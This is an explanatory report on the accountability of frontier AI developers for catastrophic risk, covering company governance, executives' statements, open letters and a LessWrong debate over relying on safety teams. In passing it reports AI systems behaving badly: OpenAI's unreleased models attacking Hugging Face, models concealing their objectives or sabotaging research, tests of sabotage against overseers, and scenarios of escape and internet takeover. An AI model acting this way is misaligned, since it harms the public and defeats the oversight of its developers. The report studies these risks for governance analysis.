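# Accountability of frontier AI developers for catastrophic risk, and the role of internal safety teams

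## Who decides, who bears the risk, and what accountability means

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI lab xAI. Leaders of these companies have said publicly that their systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale, from mass casualties to human extinction. The companies are accountable for that risk to the extent that others can make them explain what they are doing and impose consequences if the explanation is bad.

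In Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks to the business, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers run it without enough safeguards. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The company also conceded that its models' abilities may grow faster than it can develop and test matching safety measures.

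This kind of disclosure lets investors learn the risks before they decide whether to put in their money, which a market strategist told Ortutay is one of the great things about American capital markets. People who own no shares and have never used a chatbot face the same catastrophe, but they can't avoid it by declining to invest. Any say they have comes through legislators, regulators and courts.

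### Who decides inside the companies

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Two groups share control of it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. In October 2026, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

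None of this settles who would make the final decision to release a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, found no clear answer in the filing, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier told him he had seen no explicit requirement that such a decision go to the board. Anthropic has also not published the agreement that governs the trust, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter from just before the listing.

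OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about 26% of the shares but can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must not consider stockholders' financial interests. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* traced this condition to Delaware's attorney general. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Ordinarily, though, management decides. An internal advisory group assesses the model and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

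The OpenAI Foundation's independence from the company depends on who its directors are, and for most of its first year the two boards were nearly identical. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition that follows OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

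Legal power over a chief executive can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he returned and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence of how a board would fare in a dispute over a dangerous model. It does suggest that staff and investors can undo a decision that a board had the right to make.

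Control is simpler at SpaceX, where Musk is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, and was to control more than 82% of the voting shares at the company's listing in June 2026, according to AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit are parts of large listed companies, with no trust or foundation with a safety mission above them.

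### Training, internal deployment and release

Most of the powers just described concern release, when customers get access to a model and misuse by outsiders begins. But risk also arises before release.

Risk can arise during training, when a model acquires its abilities. Engineers do not write those abilities line by line. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety research group, told reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers are in effect "growing" the model. A company therefore learns what it has made by testing it, and by then the model already exists, so a thief can steal it or it can misbehave during the test.

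The next stage is internal deployment, when a company's own staff and systems use a model before the company releases it to the public, if it ever does. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. According to Nolan's report on the filing, a model doing this work could plant weaknesses in the company's systems or in the training of the next model if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers did not intend.

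In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a power to stop releases would not, on its own, have prevented it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a mandate to review how the company develops models as well as how it deploys them. But OpenAI has not explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security", so, as Not For Private Gain observed, outsiders do not know what the committee can approve or refuse.

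### Bovens's definition

Much of the recent writing on AI accountability borrows its definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht University. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The consequences can be fines, criminal penalties, a forced resignation, a ruined reputation or a veto over the actor's decision.

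Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of a penalty, even if none is imposed. Without that possibility, he says, the actor is only providing information. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because a company or ministry can publish a great deal without any particular body having to examine it. He excludes accounts that the actor is free to give or withhold.

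A blog post about a company's safety work fails this test. A system card, the report of test results and known risks that a developer publishes with a model, also fails unless somebody can question its contents and act on the answers. Anthropic's filing comes closer to passing, because a securities regulator can question it and investors can sue over false statements in it. However, they would judge only whether the company told investors about the risk, because whether it should be running that risk at all is outside their remit.

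Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, and a private company owes the public fewer explanations than a ministry does. Later authors have extended the idea to software. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public as a third party beside the actor and the forum, which in that scheme is a regulator. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by blameworthy action is almost always enough to earn someone a place in the forum, where they may demand an explanation. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) mentions people exposed to heightened risk alongside those already harmed. Including people at risk matters for catastrophic risk, since nearly everyone alive is exposed and the catastrophe has no victims yet.

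### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a plumber leaves a joint loose and water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. He is morally responsible because he was careless, even if nobody traces the leak. He is accountable if the building's manager can call him back, ask what he did, judge the answer and stop hiring him. Liability is a legal duty to pay for the damage. The plumber's employer may be liable despite having done nothing wrong, and an insurer may pay the bill without anyone questioning the plumber.

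Writers use the word "accountability" in different ways. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), for example, treats liability as one part of accountability. That fits a trial, where a court questions the defendant and gives judgement, much better than a confidential settlement, where a company can pay without explaining anything.

Moral responsibility can likewise exist without a forum. Another paper by Bovens, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an official or organization, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a forum can hold the actor to account. A chief executive who worries deeply about the dangers of AI may well have the virtue even if no one can hold that executive to account.

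### Why catastrophic risk strains the relation

Each part of Bovens's relation works best after a familiar kind of failure. Air crash investigators can compare a new crash with earlier ones. No such record exists for an AI catastrophe, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concedes that the conditions that could trigger one remain poorly understood. A forum therefore has no settled standard for judging a developer's safeguards. A clean history is also weak evidence of safety. If a company's work carried a 2% chance of disaster each year, the company would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without one.

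The companies hold most of the evidence that exists. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company governs itself because the law does not require it to make very much public. Axios went further and wrote that the companies are racing ahead with "no required oversight". That is roughly true of federal law, but it leaves out state law. Under California's SB 53, OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its own published safety rules. Still, a forum that wants to know how a model behaved in testing usually has to ask the company that tested it, and the company may not know. Anthropic warned investors that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline because the models have become better at concealing their objectives.

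Even when a forum has the facts, it has to decide whom to question. This is difficult because so many people contribute to an organization's decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the whole organization as the actor, hold the person at the top answerable for everything, blame every member equally, or judge each person by their own contribution. He finds the last option the fairest, but it requires the most inside information, which outsiders lack here. Holding the person at the top answerable is easier, and it is hardly unfair at a company where the chief executive makes the release decision.

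Consequences are the weakest part of accountability for catastrophic risk, because a penalty imposed after the harm deters a developer only to the extent that it expects to pay. The expected penalty is *p* × *s* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *s* is the chance that both a court and a defendant still exist afterwards, and *F* is the size of the penalty. For extinction, *s* is zero, so the expected penalty is zero however large a legislature makes *F*. For smaller catastrophes, *s* is above zero, but *F* cannot in practice exceed what the company and its insurers can pay.

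Executives would die in an extinction too, which arguably gives them as strong a reason for care as any court could. But an executive who risks his own life for a fortune, or for the hope of curing diseases, has made a trade that other people have not agreed to. And if he believes a rival will build the same system anyway, he will think he is about as likely to die whether he stops or continues, so fear of death no longer gives him a reason to stop.

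For the largest harms, the questions and the consequences have to come before the harm occurs. Bovens regards accountability as mainly retrospective, but his account allows for this. He mentions ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before they travel to Brussels, and who may have to change it if they fail to convince the committee. Retrospective accountability can also come before a disaster, because a forum can judge reckless conduct, such as a skipped test or an ignored alarm, as soon as it has happened.

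For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference report similarly recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds that developers set in advance, and a way to shut the system down. Governments are mostly not ready to act as the forum. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the report assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

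### The kinds of internal safety team

Much of the evidence for judging a developer before any harm occurs comes from the developer's own employees. Internal safety teams are the staff whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their company's models. Companies divide this work differently, but five kinds of job recur.

Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, and to check whether the models do. Some work on interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings instead of only watching its behavior. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that auditing models for alignment is "starting to get really hard".

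Evaluators of dangerous capabilities test what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own, for instance whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. Their results show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a company has promised stronger safeguards or a halt.

Safeguards teams deal with misuse by customers. They train models to refuse certain requests, build filters and monitors, and close abusive accounts. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

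Security staff protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. They also have to keep models from getting out of test environments.

Policy staff help write the company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. They also deal with governments and often have to explain the other teams' findings to people who cannot check them.

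## How executives answer questions about catastrophic risk

Few people outside an AI company will ever question its safety staff, but AI executives have talked about catastrophe in public for more than a decade. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, has collected statements by the companies' leaders up to November 2025. Except when testifying to Congress, the executives could mostly choose whether to give these accounts, so the statements are not accountability under Bovens's definition, but they do show what an executive had acknowledged and when.

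### From 2015 to 2025

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That June, while he was helping to set up OpenAI, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", adding that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk, who also co-founded OpenAI, had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014.

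In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) signed a one-sentence warning drafted by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several of their co-founders and two co-founders of xAI also signed. The Future of Life Institute lists no signer from Meta. The warning did not specify who should reduce the risk or how, so it did not commit the signers to any action.

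Some executives have given numerical estimates of the risk. Musk told a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Musk and Amodei did not define the bad outcome, so their figures are hard to compare with each other or with Hubinger's. All three estimates are personal judgements, with no published calculation for outsiders to check. Still, a chief executive who has named a figure like 25% would struggle to claim after a disaster that he had not foreseen the risk.

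Altman's answers became milder as OpenAI grew. In 2023 he urged senators to require federal licenses and outside audits for powerful AI. That November he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. In May 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In an essay that year, he predicted that living through the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". He may have changed his mind as he watched people use the technology. But over the same two years OpenAI became one of the most valuable private companies in the world, and approval rules would have cost it much more in 2025 than in 2023.

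### Reasons to continue

The most direct answer is to admit the danger and continue developing AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to wield it. He listed AI companies among the sources of risk. Axios reported that AI was then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI.

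His reason for carrying on was that others would build it anyway. If one company stopped, he argued, its rivals would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same argument about the country as a whole in September 2026, when he said America can't pause because the Chinese won't.

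The argument is plausible for a single lab with several close rivals. But every one of those rivals can make it too, so it justifies staying in the race for the companies Amodei considers careless as much as for his own. It also rests on the assumption that the race is outside the companies' control, when each company that stays in adds to the pressure on the rest. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was narrowing the range of actions people would consider while presenting himself as the reasonable man between two extremes.

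Other executives answer by citing AI's benefits. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Amodei cites the benefits even when he is asking for restraint. In the passage quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), his September 2026 essay calling for a slowdown begins with his belief that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, people would die because of a delay. But few people propose giving up the cures permanently, so the fair comparison, which Pichai's remark leaves out, is between the extra risk of going fast and the harm done by getting the cures a few years later.

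### Safety frameworks and governments

Executives also point to their safety staff, or to the safety framework those staff apply. In August 2026 the two leading labs did this within a few days of each other and reached opposite conclusions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. The following Tuesday OpenAI paused some of its model work, and Altman wrote that the company had "always said" it would act if capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. OpenAI had already slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its framework. It was rewriting that framework, most of which dated from 2023.

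Whether this kind of answer is good enough depends largely on how much power the safety staff have, but also on what outsiders get to see. In a September essay, Amodei conceded that Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Executives also appeal to governments. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He wanted binding rules like those for cars, airplanes and drugs because he thought laws that only require transparency were no longer enough, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The week before, OpenAI had argued that the pace of innovation should not be left to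 "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

There is a good case for this answer, since only governments can bind every company at once, but it is less convincing from a company that opposes the resulting bills. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, has criticized OpenAI for trying to weaken or block proposals to require outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. He says technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly.

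### Dismissal and silence

For years Meta's leaders rejected the premise of such questions. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." in October 2024 and said he would first want to see the hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. Mark Zuckerberg was less scornful. In an interview that year, he called deception by AI one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta concentrated on the risks it could see today, though he thought people were right to focus on biological weapons. He also said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI.

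Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public, which gives critics less to argue with than a dismissal would. The Future of Life Institute found no discussion of extreme risks by him or his company before autumn 2025. He may not have much choice, since Reuters reported that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. One of the lab's researchers, Chen Deli, did tell a state-backed conference in November 2025 that he was pessimistic about AI's overall effect on society, but he was talking mainly about the end of human work.

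Chinese executives differ from one another as much as American ones do. Peng Zhang, chief executive of Z.ai, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That goes well beyond the one-sentence statement that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in May 2023.

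### Whom the companies make responsible

Individual remarks may not reflect a company's settled position, so *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish on their own websites. The researchers searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "responsibility" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, all collected by July 2025, included 38 company updates and 28 opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording builds authority and makes some arrangements seem natural. Two of them developed a set of labels on sample documents, and one applied the labels to the whole collection.

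De and colleagues, who define accountability as Bovens does, found that the companies spread responsibility for preventing harm very widely. Google, for instance, called companies and developers the front line of defense against bad actors, asked governments and civil society for more guidance, and warned about users who trust AI too much. The companies were much vaguer about accountability. They rarely made clear who would have to explain a harm that had already happened, or who would face consequences for it. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability rules, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible".

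A lab can reasonably share the work of prevention with others, since it can't write laws or stop every customer from misusing its product. But listing everyone who shared that work is an inadequate answer if it is the only one executives give after something has gone wrong.

De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive, that they do not generalize beyond three companies, and that public documents can't show what happens inside the companies. Their search terms also favored pages about responsibility, many of which concern ordinary harms, such as bias, more than catastrophe. Without a comparison group, such as drug companies or airlines, the study can't establish whether AI developers are unusually vague. The researchers stopped collecting documents before California enacted SB 53, which gave some of the companies' promises legal force.

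### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, employees of the leading labs made a more specific appeal to governments in an open letter. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that the companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need more time. But each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

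Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who endorsed the letter, reproduced an early count by company, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers on July 28 | Share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei and co-founders including Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
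| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Not in the count | Not in the count | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist |

Zvi does not name Altman among the signers, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. SpaceX was the only notable absence. The change was large for Meta, whose previous chief AI scientist had been the industry's best-known skeptic.

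The letter shifts the duty to act from any single company to all of them together and to the governments that would coordinate them. If someone asks why Anthropic doesn't stop, the signers would answer that no company can usefully stop alone. Leo Gao, a signer at OpenAI, said that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally, so everyone must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

A lab that halted completely would probably lose its influence while the others carried on, but many useful steps fall short of a halt. Zvi thinks all the labs are massively underinvesting in safety work and that shifting resources to it would be in each lab's own interest, even if it slowed capabilities growth a little. OpenAI's pause in August, three weeks after the letter, showed that a company could stop some of its work without a treaty. A collective duty is also hard to enforce. The signers set no date,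 trigger or amount of slowing, so if the tools never appear, no particular company will have broken its word. Coordination between competitors carries legal risk too, and the letter has already drawn an antitrust suit.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter downplayed the danger. Its opening sentence says that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is not guaranteed. Soares wrote that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately, and engineers who began by praising the better commutes would look bad. Zvi agreed that the sentence was weak but defended its vagueness, because fewer people would have signed a plainer version.

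### The calls of September 2026

On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist went further than the letter. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026). He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become widespread until the industry agreed on common safety bars. He wanted those bars to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

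He also explained why OpenAI continues to build more capable models. The best argument he could see for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other people's AI, for instance by securing critical computer systems before attackers reach them, though he warned against using this as an excuse for recklessness. OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it believes it cannot stay at the frontier otherwise. He added that this did not mean he thought greatly accelerating such research was the right collective choice.

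Six days later, shortly after one of his researchers had publicly resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". In January he had not seen how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, and he had thought the 2023 campaign for a pause was premature because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now he wrote that the last few months had convinced him of the need for "even more prudence", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. He changed his mind because recursive self-improvement was under way across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

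Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei promised one measure Anthropic would take alone, which was to give outside evaluators employee-level access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. His other proposals depended on governments, first to agree on common standards among democratic countries and then to coordinate to some extent with authoritarian ones. Anthropic did not commit to slowing down if its rivals kept their pace.

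Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators similar access. Musk wrote "Dario is right", days after dismissing an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op". Musk also sells data center capacity to Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its chief executive's essays. Even so, by mid-September the heads of three competing labs had said publicly that the field was moving too fast, but none had offered to slow down unilaterally.

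### Whether talk of extinction serves the companies

Critics have long suspected that executives warn of extinction because it benefits their companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the American cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to future dangers, which makes documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and the companies look like the only ones who can control their creations. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but that none of them kept to it. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning and, moments later, praised the companies' voluntary rules.

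Other critics see a commercial motive in the call to slow down. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In the Chinese business commentary *阿莫迪的响指*, 锦缎 (2026) argued that Amodei's essay gave investors a flattering explanation for slower revenue growth just before Anthropic's share offering. 锦缎 added that evaluators inside the company would work like a banking license, reassuring customers in finance and medicine and keeping smaller competitors out. 锦缎 still accepted that Amodei's reasons for alarm were sound. The commentary's bleakest guess was that the danger is real and the leaders also want to make their lead permanent.

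The usual reply is that businesses facing regulation play down their risks. Tobacco companies did, and Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always minimized the risk of accidents. Most of the technology industry still plays down the risks of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven. If frightening people were good for business, more executives would presumably do it, and Altman would not have toned down his warnings as his company grew.

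This reply works well against the claim of an industry-wide plot. It is weaker against a charge aimed at one company, because Nvidia sells chips to everybody and gains nothing from strict rules on frontier models, while a leading lab with a reputation for caution might gain quite a lot. The executives are probably sincere, since Altman and Musk were voicing these fears before OpenAI had anything to sell. But that does little to answer the charge, because a sincere person can still prefer the remedy that suits his company.

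How a company responds to a remedy that would cost it money is better evidence than what its executives say. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models adopt safety plans against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, although leaders at OpenAI and Google had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. The governor vetoed the bill.

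## Whether pointing to safety staff answers the concern

An executive who answers a question about catastrophe by pointing to the company's safety staff is delegating the answer. The reasoning is that people who understand the danger are dealing with it, so the chief executive doesn't have to personally defend the whole enterprise. Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debating AI risk, argued for more than 40 comments about whether this response is adequate.

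### The LessWrong exchange

The argument began below a post about *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Duvenaud, Benton and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic and several outside researchers. The paper presents tests of whether a model can undermine people's efforts to measure it, oversee it and make decisions with its help. Readers were discussing AI control, which means arranging a model's use so that it can't do serious damage even if it tries. Some control researchers expect control to fail for sufficiently intelligent systems, and a newcomer to the field asked whether that meant doom. Another reader explained that the usual plan is to keep roughly human-level models under control, then have them help align the superhuman models that come later. The newcomer asked what the leading labs' plan was, reasoning that a large group of people would hardly work so hard at something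 they expected to fail.

In the thread under *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models*, a commenter named Ben replied, "Not cynical enough!" He wrote that the labs' leaders were making billions and faced little social pressure to change course, so they had found it easy to rationalize what they were doing. He added that almost none of them had published a justification for risking everyone's life while getting rich, let alone argued with a critic.

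The newcomer thought this a little unfair. Amodei and Altman had written essays about the good advanced AI could do, which was an implicit justification. The labs had published safety plans, Anthropic's safety papers were well regarded on LessWrong itself, and the company had set up a team to stress-test its alignment methods.

Ben then proposed, as a minimum standard, that anyone getting very rich by building machines they believe could kill everyone should debate a serious critic at least once about why they are doing it and whether it will turn out well. He suggested Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the problem for much longer. The newcomer disagreed, arguing that it doesn't matter who makes an argument. On this view, a critic who says a technical obstacle rules out safe AI has been answered once a specialist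 shows that it doesn't, and a chief executive's job is to hire people who can give such answers.

Ben argued that people who hold power over others without their consent owe them an answer. Employees agree to let a boss fire them, and customers agree to a purchase, but children never agreed to their parents' power, and the public never agreed to let AI companies endanger it. He compared himself to a peasant who complains that the royal guards beat people and wants the king to explain himself, but is told that a man in the next pub thinks the king is making good choices.

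The newcomer answered with a story about a different king, who is tired of watching his people die of disease and decides to vaccinate everybody. A council of thinkers concludes that the vaccine will kill them all. Other thinkers, the hopefuls, explain why the council is mistaken. The king points at the hopefuls, says "yeah, basically this" and goes home. The newcomer argued that the king's endorsement adds nothing to the ethics of the plan, as long as he acts on what the hopefuls said. Ben thought the story left out what happens if the king behaves badly, and that a system of power should not depend on the ruler being good and right.

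The newcomer is correct that a sound argument stays sound whoever makes it. But the vaccine story assumes that the king follows the hopefuls' plan, and his subjects have no way of checking. The newcomer came close to conceding this, writing that whether companies actually follow promising alignment techniques "is an entirely different question". For anyone exposed to the risk, it is probably the main question. A researcher can show that a precaution would work, but only someone with authority over the company can promise that the company will take it. Ben noted that when DeepMind's alignment team replied to Yudkowsky's arguments, it said explicitly that it was not speaking for the leadership.

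Ben's proposed remedy, debate, is weaker than his complaint. Debates reward quick talkers, and an executive who lost one could go back to work the next morning, as the newcomer pointed out. In Bovens's terms, a debate includes questions and a judgement but hardly any consequences. It is also unclear which critic, or which version of the criticism, an executive would have to face. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that they could find no standard argument to respond to. They run Mechanize, an AI company that does not build frontier models, and they still replied to their critics in writing under their own names, so the difficulty evidently does not prevent a reply.

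Part of Ben's complaint is now out of date, because in January 2026 Amodei published a defence that admits the danger and gives a reason for continuing. But he could choose which objections to answer in an essay, and an opponent in a debate would not give him that choice.

### What a safety team can settle

The two commenters were partly answering different questions. Someone worried about a frontier developer might want to know whether anyone there is working on the danger, whether there is a sound argument that the company's plans are safe, who decides what the company does, and who suffers if that decision is wrong.

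Having a safety team shows that someone is working on the danger, but not that the work is adequate. The newcomer complained that critics can call any amount of safety work marginal because there is no objective benchmark. Ben replied that people can always ask for more, but a particular request may be reasonable. Here the lack of a benchmark weakens the company's case at least as much as the critic's, since the company is the one asking for trust.

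Safety staff can help most with the question of whether a sound argument for safety exists. They know the models and can spot a bad argument that would fool an outsider. But they can only report what they find. One reader of the sabotage paper asked whether tests that clearly showed models can sabotage their overseers would count as a success or a failure. The tests would have worked, but the result would be terrible news. Another commenter described a case in which tests show that a model could probably escape if it wanted to, and researchers can find no adequate countermeasure except not using it.

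An executive who defers to the experts also has to accept their warnings. In 2024 the newcomer cited Anthropic's stress-testing team as a reason for optimism. Two years later, Evan Hubinger, who leads that work, and OpenAI's chief scientist were both publicly warning that the danger remained serious. Pointing to such people shows that the company employs serious researchers, but their published views are not an assurance that its plans are safe.

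If a safety team established that a project carried a 1% chance of human extinction, someone would still have to decide whether to accept that risk. With about eight billion people alive, it amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting people who would have been born later. Whether faster cures for disease would justify that risk is a moral and political question, and skill at testing models gives researchers no special right to answer it for everyone else.

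Having safety staff also doesn't settle who decides. Usually they advise and an executive chooses. A reply to a question addressed to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the sabotage paper, described a possible crisis at a lab. In it, the company can be confident that a misaligned model won't sabotage it only if it uses expensive safeguards or unacceptable levels of oversight, and its competitors are going to deploy something similar regardless. Researchers can work out how much the safeguards would cost, but whoever runs the company must decide whether to use them and fall behind.

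The public would suffer in a catastrophe regardless of how a developer staffs its safety work. A safety team may make the harm less likely, which is the best reason to have one. However, it cannot consent to the remaining risk on the public's behalf, and it would be a poor target for blame if an executive had overruled it.

### Whether sharing the danger is reason enough for care

Late in the exchange, the newcomer added accountability to the vaccine story by having the king take the same vaccine as everyone else. Altman and Amodei have families, and money would be no use to them if AI killed everyone. The newcomer inferred that most people building AI must believe we will be fine.

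That inference fails for Amodei, who kept building despite his own estimate of 25%. Sharing the danger also doesn't help a king judge whether the vaccine is safe. It gives him a reason to want a good one, but he would presumably want that anyway.

Ben objected that the ruler might deceive himself. Nobody would adopt a medicine that killed every patient within a week. But if it harmed one patient in ten, or killed people only ten years later, and a neighbouring country offered the ruler a lucrative deal to use it, he might well persuade himself that it was good. The deterrent depends on the risk he perceives. If the true chance of disaster is 20% and he has convinced himself it is 2%, fear for his own life deters him only a tenth as much as it should, while everyone else still faces the 20% risk.

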